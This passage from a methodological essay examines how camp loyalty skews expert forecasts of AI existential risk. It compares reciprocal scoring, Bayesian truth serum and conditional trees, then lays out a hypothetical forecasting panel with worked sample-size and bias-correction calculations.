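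The prize works much better if the two groups have opposite stakes. If one group gains standing from high answers and the other gains equally from low ones, solving the equations for both gives a lean of b/(2α + 4π) in each direction. With π = 4, the lean falls from 5 points to 0.6. The organiser should therefore pay each group for predicting the other.

This also hides honest disagreement. If one group believes 20 per cent, the other believes 0.1 per cent, and neither has a group stake, the same payments lead them to report 11.2 and 8.9 per cent. Someone who saw only the reports would think the two sides nearly agreed. The organiser can avoid this by asking people separately for their own belief and paying them only for predicting the other group's, but then the payment gives nobody a reason to be honest about their own belief.

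Karger and colleagues suggest recruiting forecasters with strong records, so that nobody expects the others to be biased. But as with seed questions, a good record on neutral subjects does not rule out bias on charged ones. They also worry that forecasters will ignore information the other team lacks. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10 per cent chance of finding an article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5 per cent. But outsiders have almost no chance of finding an AI company's confidential test results, so an employee who knew about them would earn more by forecasting as if they didn't.

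*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends reciprocal scoring for questions about human survival, where feedback comes too slowly for ordinary scoring. The 2022 tournament collected participants' predictions of each other's forecasts. These predictions help measure how well each side knows the other's views, even when they can't show who is right about AI.

### Bayesian truth serum

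Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, rewards people whose answer turns out to be more common than respondents predicted. Each respondent chooses an answer, such as "above 10 per cent" or "10 per cent or below", and also predicts what share of respondents will choose each one. Someone who chooses answer k receives

ln(x_k / y_k) + α × the sum over all answers j of x_j ln(z_j / x_j).

Here x is the share of people who chose an answer, y is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and z is this person's own prediction. The positive weight α sets how much predictions count.

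The first term is the information score. Suppose 30 per cent of respondents choose "above 10 per cent" when everyone had predicted that 20 per cent would. Each of them gets ln(0.3/0.2), or about 0.41. The other 70 per cent, compared with a predicted 80, each get ln(0.7/0.8), or about −0.13. The second term, the prediction score, is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. Here everyone gets about −0.03, before multiplying by α.

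Honest answers should score higher because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Suppose experts initially think it equally likely that 60 or 20 per cent of them consider the risk high. An expert who considers it high then gives the higher figure a 75 per cent chance and expects 50 per cent of colleagues to agree. One who considers it low expects only 33 per cent to consider it high. Each therefore thinks the average prediction will understate how common their own opinion is. If everyone else answers honestly, the expert who considers the risk high expects an information score of 0.11 for saying so and −0.19 for saying the opposite.

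Karger and colleagues cite experiments by Frank and co-authors (2017) in which Prelec's method made people more honest in online surveys. They also describe choice matching, a related method by Cvitanić and co-authors (2019) that scores respondents partly on the predictions of others who chose the same answer. The proofs that honest answers raise a respondent's expected score require respondents to start with the same beliefs about how common each type of person is. Prelec's proof also requires a large number of respondents.

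Strong group identities can remove that shared starting point or make it useless. Suppose everyone knows that 30 per cent of a panel are safety researchers who always answer "high", and that the rest always answer "low". Everyone then correctly predicts a 30/70 split, so both answers score ln 1, which is zero. Panellists gain nothing by answering honestly, so a little social approval is enough to determine their answers.

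Loyalty that the panel doesn't predict is worse, because the method rewards it. Suppose 20 per cent of the panel believe the risk is high, everyone predicts that 20 per cent will answer "high", and another 10 per cent give that answer to please their colleagues. All 30 per cent score 0.41, including those who lied, while the people who honestly answered "low" score −0.13.

Scores can also change because people misjudge their opponents. If worried respondents overestimate how many others share their worry, as they did in the 2022 tournament, they might raise the average predicted share of "high" answers to 35 per cent. The same 30 per cent who answered "high" would then score ln(0.3/0.35), or −0.15, even if they had all been honest.

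Bayesian truth serum is best suited to a large, varied group whose members don't know how many people are in each camp. Even there, it can only make people report what they believe, so it doesn't correct motivated reasoning.

### Getting opponents to work on the same question

The 2023 project hardly changed the views of either the sceptics or the concerned participants, so more discussion of the same kind probably won't bring them to agree.

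A useful check for misunderstanding is to ask people to write out their opponents' argument until the opponents accept the summary. This probably does little to reduce bias, however, since imagining the other side's thoughts made no noticeable difference in the 2020 election experiment.

A more demanding exercise is to put your own numbers into your opponent's model. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests this as a way to compare how people think. The post also points out that correcting a flawed model is easier than building one from nothing. Suppose two people agree to break the risk into three steps:

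| Step | Concerned forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Very powerful AI arrives by 2100 | 90% | 90% |
| If so, it pursues goals that endanger people | 50% | 5% |
| If so, people fail to stop it | 45% | 2% |
| Overall risk | 20% | 0.09% |

The sceptic's overall estimate would rise to 0.9 per cent if they adopted the concerned forecaster's figure for dangerous goals, and to 2 per cent if they instead adopted the figure for failing to stop the AI. The pair should therefore spend more of their time on whether people could stop it. The overall estimate may also carry more of an identity stake than the individual steps, since few people signal loyalty by how they answer a narrow technical question. But a forecaster who can multiply the steps together can adjust each one until the overall estimate matches what their group expects.

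Agreeing on cruxes in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result. Someone who has specified the event, the deadline and the intended change in their estimate has less room to call a failed prediction a near miss, as Tetlock's experts did. The two sides also need to agree on who will judge the outcome. Otherwise they can still dispute whether an AI system "really" avoided being shut down.

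Organisers of mixed panels must decide when members should see each other's forecasts. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (Lukyanov, 2025) models two experts who each report twice, and assumes that changing a forecast can make an expert look incompetent. In the model, learning that a colleague agrees encourages an expert to keep the first forecast and ignore new evidence. Decisions are most accurate when the organiser reveals some agreements, but no disagreements, while the experts are revising. An expert who hears nothing can't be sure that the colleague agrees, and so is more willing to follow the evidence.

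On an AI panel, members of the same camp could reassure each other in this way. The organiser might therefore circulate everyone's evidence and arguments but withhold the numbers until after the second forecast. This conflicts with the IDEA protocol, in which experts see how their estimates compare before they discuss them. Field trials support the protocol, while Lukyanov's proposal so far rests only on theory, but the trials didn't test whether seeing the numbers helped. An organiser could test this by showing the numbers to a random half of the panel before the second forecast.

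Researchers have tried conditional trees and structured disagreement on AI risk but have not directly tested whether either reduces identity bias. Most of the evidence for the other methods comes from topics other than AI risk.

| Method | What it could change | Tried on AI risk? | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Reports shaded for approval | Some polls are anonymous; evidence of an effect comes from economists and stock analysts | People repeat their public number or colleagues recognise them |
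| Publishing only the balance of leanings | Reports shaded for approval | Extrapolated from theory | Outsiders already know who leans which way |
| Conditional trees | Beliefs, if people respond to the answers as they said they would | Yes, with 21 AI experts | Nobody can score the conditional estimates |
| Reciprocal scoring | Reports and effort | Partly: the 2022 tournament collected predictions of others' forecasts; the accuracy test used other subjects | A like-minded reference group rewards its own norm |
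| Bayesian truth serum | Reports | Extrapolated from online surveys | Known camps remove the reward for honesty, and hidden loyalty earns one |
| Structured disagreement | Beliefs, by correcting misunderstandings and sharing evidence | Yes, in 2022 and 2023 | Both sides understand each other and still don't move |

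## A worked design for an AI risk panel

This hypothetical panel would ask forecasters for the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, and would test whether loyalty to a camp affects their answers. A randomised comparison of named and anonymous answers would measure how much forecasters shade their reports. Questions that resolve within about a year would measure each camp's directional bias. The panel's numbers are illustrative unless attributed to a named source.

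### Recruiting the two camps

The closest precedent is the 2023 project that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which had 11 people in each camp. They chose sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the 2022 tournament, and concerned participants whom they expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10 per cent. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters and all the concerned participants were domain experts, so any difference between the camps could have been due to profession.

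To avoid this, the new panel would have 180 people in each camp, half of them AI experts and half experienced forecasters. Everyone would give a first estimate in a screening questionnaire, and the same two cutoffs would determine their group. Another 40 people, with estimates between 1 and 10 per cent, would form a middle group. Experts in both camps should meet the same entry standard, regardless of their views. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, required two years in a relevant job or three research contributions.

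Before anyone forecasts, the organisers would separately record each person's employer, funders, shareholdings and published risk estimates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) counts people as affiliated with effective altruism if they have funding ties to the movement, endorse it, or work on AI safety. That is a sensible way to estimate the largest plausible number of affiliated people, but it combines money, identity and expertise, which this panel needs to distinguish. Lukyanov and Salakhov add that the record should be specific to each question. For example, an AI company's employee may have an interest in high forecasts of what AI can do and low forecasts of accidents.

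Recruiting this many people would be hard. About 7 per cent of the 4,013 experts on LEAP's lists took part, and at that rate 400 participants would require about 5,700 invitations. Response rates also varied with affiliation. The share of people with ties to effective altruism rose from 14 per cent of those invited to 28 per cent of those who responded, while the share of staff from leading AI companies fell from 18 per cent to 8 per cent.

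### Named and anonymous answers

A few weeks after the screening, a computer would assign half of each camp to have their answers published under their names and the other half to have theirs published anonymously. Everyone would have to agree to either arrangement before learning which one they had, because people with unpopular views might otherwise drop out when told they would be named.

Participants would answer before any discussion, so that people in one arm could not influence people in the other. This fits the IDEA protocol, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies to AI.

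If people shade their answers to please their own camp, named concerned participants will give higher estimates than anonymous concerned participants, and named sceptics will give lower estimates than anonymous sceptics. The test compares answers with each other, so researchers don't have to wait until 2100 for an outcome. If naming instead moves both camps toward the middle, a likelier explanation is that people take more care when their names are attached.

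With the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power, the number of people needed in each arm is

2 × (2.80 × standard deviation / shift)².

The factor of 2 accounts for noise in both arms' averages. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 points and naming shifts them by 5 points, each arm needs 2 × 11.2², or about 250 people.

A standard deviation of 20 points is plausible for the concerned camp. The 11 concerned participants' first estimates in 2023 ranged from 4 to 65 per cent. A sample of 11 from a normal distribution typically spans about 3.2 standard deviations, so that range implies a standard deviation of about 19 points. The standard deviation could be higher in a broader group. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), answers to a question about what AI researchers would predict in 2034 had standard deviations of 26 points in one group and 29 in another.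 With standard deviations that large, each arm would need between 420 and 530 people.

The screening answers make a smaller panel possible. If people's first and second estimates correlate at 0.8, controlling for the first removes 64 per cent of the variance, and the number of people needed in each arm falls from 250 to 90. The panel therefore has 180 people in each camp. However, some people will remember their first estimate and repeat it, which would hide the effect of naming.

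Sceptics need a different test because their answers start too low to fall by 5 points. In 2023 none of them started above 3 per cent. The organisers should analyse sceptics' answers in log odds, where a fall from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent counts as a shift of about 0.5. But log odds magnify differences between tiny probabilities, and one sceptic in 2023 began at 0.0000001 per cent. If the organisers treat every answer below 0.01 per cent as 0.01 per cent, the range of the sceptics' final answers suggests a standard deviation of about 1.7. Detecting a shift of 0.5 would then take about 180 sceptics per arm, or 65 after controlling for their first answers.

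Asking about a less extreme disaster would also help, because it gives sceptics slightly more room to move their forecasts. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the sceptics' median was 1 per cent and the concerned group's was 32 per cent.

### Questions that resolve within a year

The naming test can detect shading but not sincere bias, so participants would also forecast events that resolve soon and earn money under a proper scoring rule. Half of these questions would be charged, such as whether an AI model will pass a certain test of dangerous abilities by December. The rest would be neutral, such as whether battery prices will fall below a certain level.

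Before the forecasting starts, a few people from each camp would say which answer to each charged question their own camp would welcome, and which the other camp would. The organisers would keep a question only if both sides agreed on this. They would pair it with a neutral question to which the middle group gives about the same probability, so that the two are similar in difficulty. The concerned camp's preferred answer should be the more likely one in half of the charged questions and the less likely one in the other half, and it should be "yes" about as often as "no". Otherwise, overconfidence or a habit of saying yes could be mistaken for loyalty to a camp.

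Questions about AI can go out of date while a survey is still open. In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest software task an AI model would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. If more people in one camp had answered after that, that camp would have seemed better at forecasting because it had newer information. Each question should therefore stay open for only a few days.

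#### Measuring each camp's lean

To score the charged questions, the organisers would reword each one so that "yes" is the answer the concerned camp prefers. If they reverse a charged question, they also reverse its neutral partner. A camp's signed error is the number that they must subtract from the log odds of all its forecasts to make the expected number of yes outcomes equal the actual number. For example, if a camp gives every event a 50 per cent chance and 40 per cent happen, its signed error is

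ln(0.5/0.5) − ln(0.4/0.6) = 0 + 0.4 = +0.4.

Medical statisticians use a closely related measure, called calibration in the large, to check models that predict patients' risks. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* (Pavlou, Qu and colleagues, 2021) gives formulas for the number of patients needed for such checks.

Suppose the panel produced these illustrative results:

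| Camp | Error on charged questions | Error on neutral questions | Measured bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Sceptical | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.3 |

Both camps have an error of +0.1 on the neutral questions, perhaps because they expect too much change in general. Subtracting this from each camp's error on the questions with identity stakes leaves the part that appears only when those stakes are present.

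For events near 50 per cent, the standard error of each camp's signed error is about 2/√N, where N is the number of questions. To detect a difference of 0.4 between charged and neutral questions, the organisers need 8 × (2.80/0.4)² = 392 questions of each kind. For a difference of 0.3, they need almost 700. Research on medical models supports such large numbers. *External validation of clinical prediction models* reports that even 200 patients who had the outcome and 200 who did not can give imprecise estimates of calibration. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* tested a model perfectly calibrated by construction on random samples of 100 hypothetical patients, and the model looked miscalibrated in many of them.

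No one could answer 800 questions carefully, so each participant would answer 20 of each kind. Every question would then get about nine forecasts from each camp, which is enough because most of the noise comes from the outcomes rather than the forecasters. At ten minutes a question, each person's 40 questions would take nearly seven hours, spread over nine months at the pace of LEAP's monthly surveys.

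Correlated outcomes are a bigger problem. If the questions come in batches of ten and outcomes within a batch have a correlation of 0.2, 400 questions provide only as much information as about 143 independent ones. The margin of error on each measured bias grows from 0.28 to 0.46, so neither a bias of +0.4 nor one of −0.3 would be distinguishable from zero. The charged questions should therefore cover many subjects, such as accidents, laws, investment and jobs as well as test scores.

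#### Projects that measure political bias from forecasts

At least one project, the planned forecasting platform ExplicitBias, has proposed something similar for politics. It would measure each user's accuracy and political bias on politically divisive questions with clear outcomes, then use both measures to weight that user's forecasts on questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether the COVID-19 virus had a natural origin. The project has run a simulation with 1,160 volunteers and sought $4,750 for prizes in a first tournament. A simulation cannot show whether a bias measured on one kind of question carries over to the other. Weighting individuals is also harder than correcting a group, because each person answers too few questions for a reliable estimate of their bias.

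*group biases in long term policy design*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes testing policy experts in this way. It cites data from the prediction market Manifold as showing that most users have significant biases about politics, the pace of technology and the likelihood of catastrophes, and that on markets far from resolving, these biases affect people's bets much more than their general skill does. This would be very relevant to AI risk, but the post gives no figures. Bets on unresolved questions also can't yet be checked against outcomes, so the pattern shows that people bet in line with their leanings but not that their bets are wrong.

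### Correcting the estimates

Suppose the concerned camp's median estimate of catastrophe is 20 per cent and the sceptics' is 0.5 per cent. In log odds these are −1.386 and −5.293. Subtracting each camp's measured bias gives

−1.386 − 0.4 = −1.786, or 14.4 per cent, and

−5.293 + 0.3 = −4.993, or 0.67 per cent.

The concerned camp's estimate was 40 times the sceptics' and is now about 21 times. In log odds, the gap has shrunk from 3.9 to 3.2, so 82 per cent of the disagreement remains.

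The two camps' biases differ by 0.7. The organisers could estimate this gap, like any gap between groups, before any question resolves. They would need outcomes only to determine how much of it comes from each camp. The next table shows how much that split matters.

| Bias of concerned camp | Bias of sceptics | Concerned, corrected | Sceptics, corrected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.7 | 0 | 11.0% | 0.5% | 22 |
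| +0.4 | −0.3 | 14.4% | 0.67% | 21 |
| 0 | −0.7 | 20% | 1.0% | 20 |

The ratio hardly changes, but the estimates do. The panel could therefore learn fairly quickly how much of the disagreement a bias of this size would explain, but would need much longer to learn whose estimate to adjust.

The organisers should apply the correction using only the anonymous participants' forecasts, for both the catastrophe estimates and the measured biases. If they measured the bias on named forecasts and subtracted it from anonymous estimates, they would be correcting for shading that the anonymous estimates do not contain.

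### What could go wrong

The most serious doubt is whether a bias on one-year questions carries over to questions about 2100. In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-run accuracy was unrelated to their long-run risk estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes calibration against known outcomes as a key unresolved problem in the field. The bias could well be larger on distant questions, where people have less data to restrain them. If it were twice as large, the corrected estimates would be 10.1 and 0.91 per cent, a ratio of 11. It would have to be 5.6 times as large to account for the whole gap. The organisers could test whether the bias changes with the time horizon by including some questions that resolve in three months and others in three years.

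A bias could also fail to carry over because the short questions measure something else. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute found that both experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. Correcting for this would have raised both groups' forecasts of AI progress. Raising their estimates of extinction by the same amount would be a mistake, because an AI that is unexpectedly good at mathematics is not necessarily more likely to kill people.

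Participants may not believe that their answers are anonymous. If only 60 per cent of the anonymous arm believe it, and the rest answer as if they were named, a true shift of 5 points will look like 3. Detecting a 3-point shift takes about 700 people per arm, or 250 after controlling for the first answers. An outside body could hold the list of names, and the organisers could ask participants afterwards to estimate the chance that a colleague could identify them. Written reasons are a particular risk because people have recognisable writing styles. Rosenberg and colleagues gave participants aliases and changed all their quotations to American spelling.

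Recruiting people as members of a camp may strengthen their loyalty to it. In the 2023 project, moderators stepped in a few times when discussions became combative. Some sceptics also disliked their label. One put "risk-concerned" in scare quotes because they considered themselves concerned too, and another said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The new panel could avoid the labels and sort people privately. Field found two clusters of beliefs among experts, that AI is a controllable tool and that it is an uncontrollable agent, so a few questions about such beliefs could help with the sorting.

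The organisers could also test whether labels matter by telling a random half of each arm that they were invited to represent a camp, and telling the other half nothing about camps. This needs no extra participants, because everyone still counts in the comparison of named and anonymous answers. But finding out whether naming has a larger effect on people with a label would take about four times as many people, if the difference between the two effects were as large as the average effect.

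Finally, a correction can remove real knowledge. Suppose half of the concerned camp have a bias of +0.8, while the other half work at AI companies, know more than anyone else and have no bias. The camp's average bias is +0.4, so the correction takes too little from the first half and lowers the second half's unbiased estimates. Comparing signed errors within each camp, by employer and field, would reveal large differences in bias. The comparison would not detect knowledge that matters only for the long-run question, such as a sound theoretical argument about what very advanced AI would do.

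The measured bias also does not show that identity is the cause, because a camp can lean one way when its members have read the same misleading sources. Thaler's test of trust in messages could help if it used obscure facts about AI instead of political ones, because it largely rules out differences in what people already knew.

### What to publish

The organisers should publish each camp's raw and corrected estimates side by side, with the range of answers as well as the median. To correct the whole distribution, they would subtract the camp's bias from the log odds of every answer. The illustrative results might look like this:

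| | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Raw median | 20% | 0.5% |
| Raw range of the middle half | 8% to 40% | 0.1% to 2% |
| Measured bias | +0.4 ± 0.46 | −0.3 ± 0.46 |
| Corrected median | 14.4% | 0.67% |
| Corrected median if the bias is at either end of its margin | 9.5% to 21% | 0.42% to 1.1% |
| Corrected range of the middle half | 5.5% to 30.9% | 0.13% to 2.7% |

The organisers should never publish only a pooled number. The average of 20 and 0.5 per cent is 10.25 per cent, an estimate that would be unusual in either camp. Averaging the log odds instead gives 3.4 per cent. If the panel had 70 concerned members for every 30 sceptics, the ordinary average would rise to 14.2 per cent without anyone changing their mind. A reader who saw only one of these figures would not know that the panel disagreed, or how much the figure depended on whom the organisers invited and how they averaged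 the forecasts.

The release should also include the naming test results, the number of dropouts in each arm, and every charged question with its outcome and the answer each camp preferred. The organisers should register the cutoffs, the pairing of questions and the correction formula before the first forecast, because they may belong to a camp themselves.

Individual forecasts can be public too, if the anonymous ones carry aliases. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, which contains the data and code from the 2023 project, lists each person's conditional forecasts under an alias, alongside their camp. Adding employer and field would let colleagues identify some people, so the panel should publish those details only as totals for groups of, say, ten or more. It should also publish measured biases only for groups. The Effective Altruism Forum post points out that experts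 have little reason to let anyone measure and disclose their biases, and a panel that published them for individuals would have trouble finding members.
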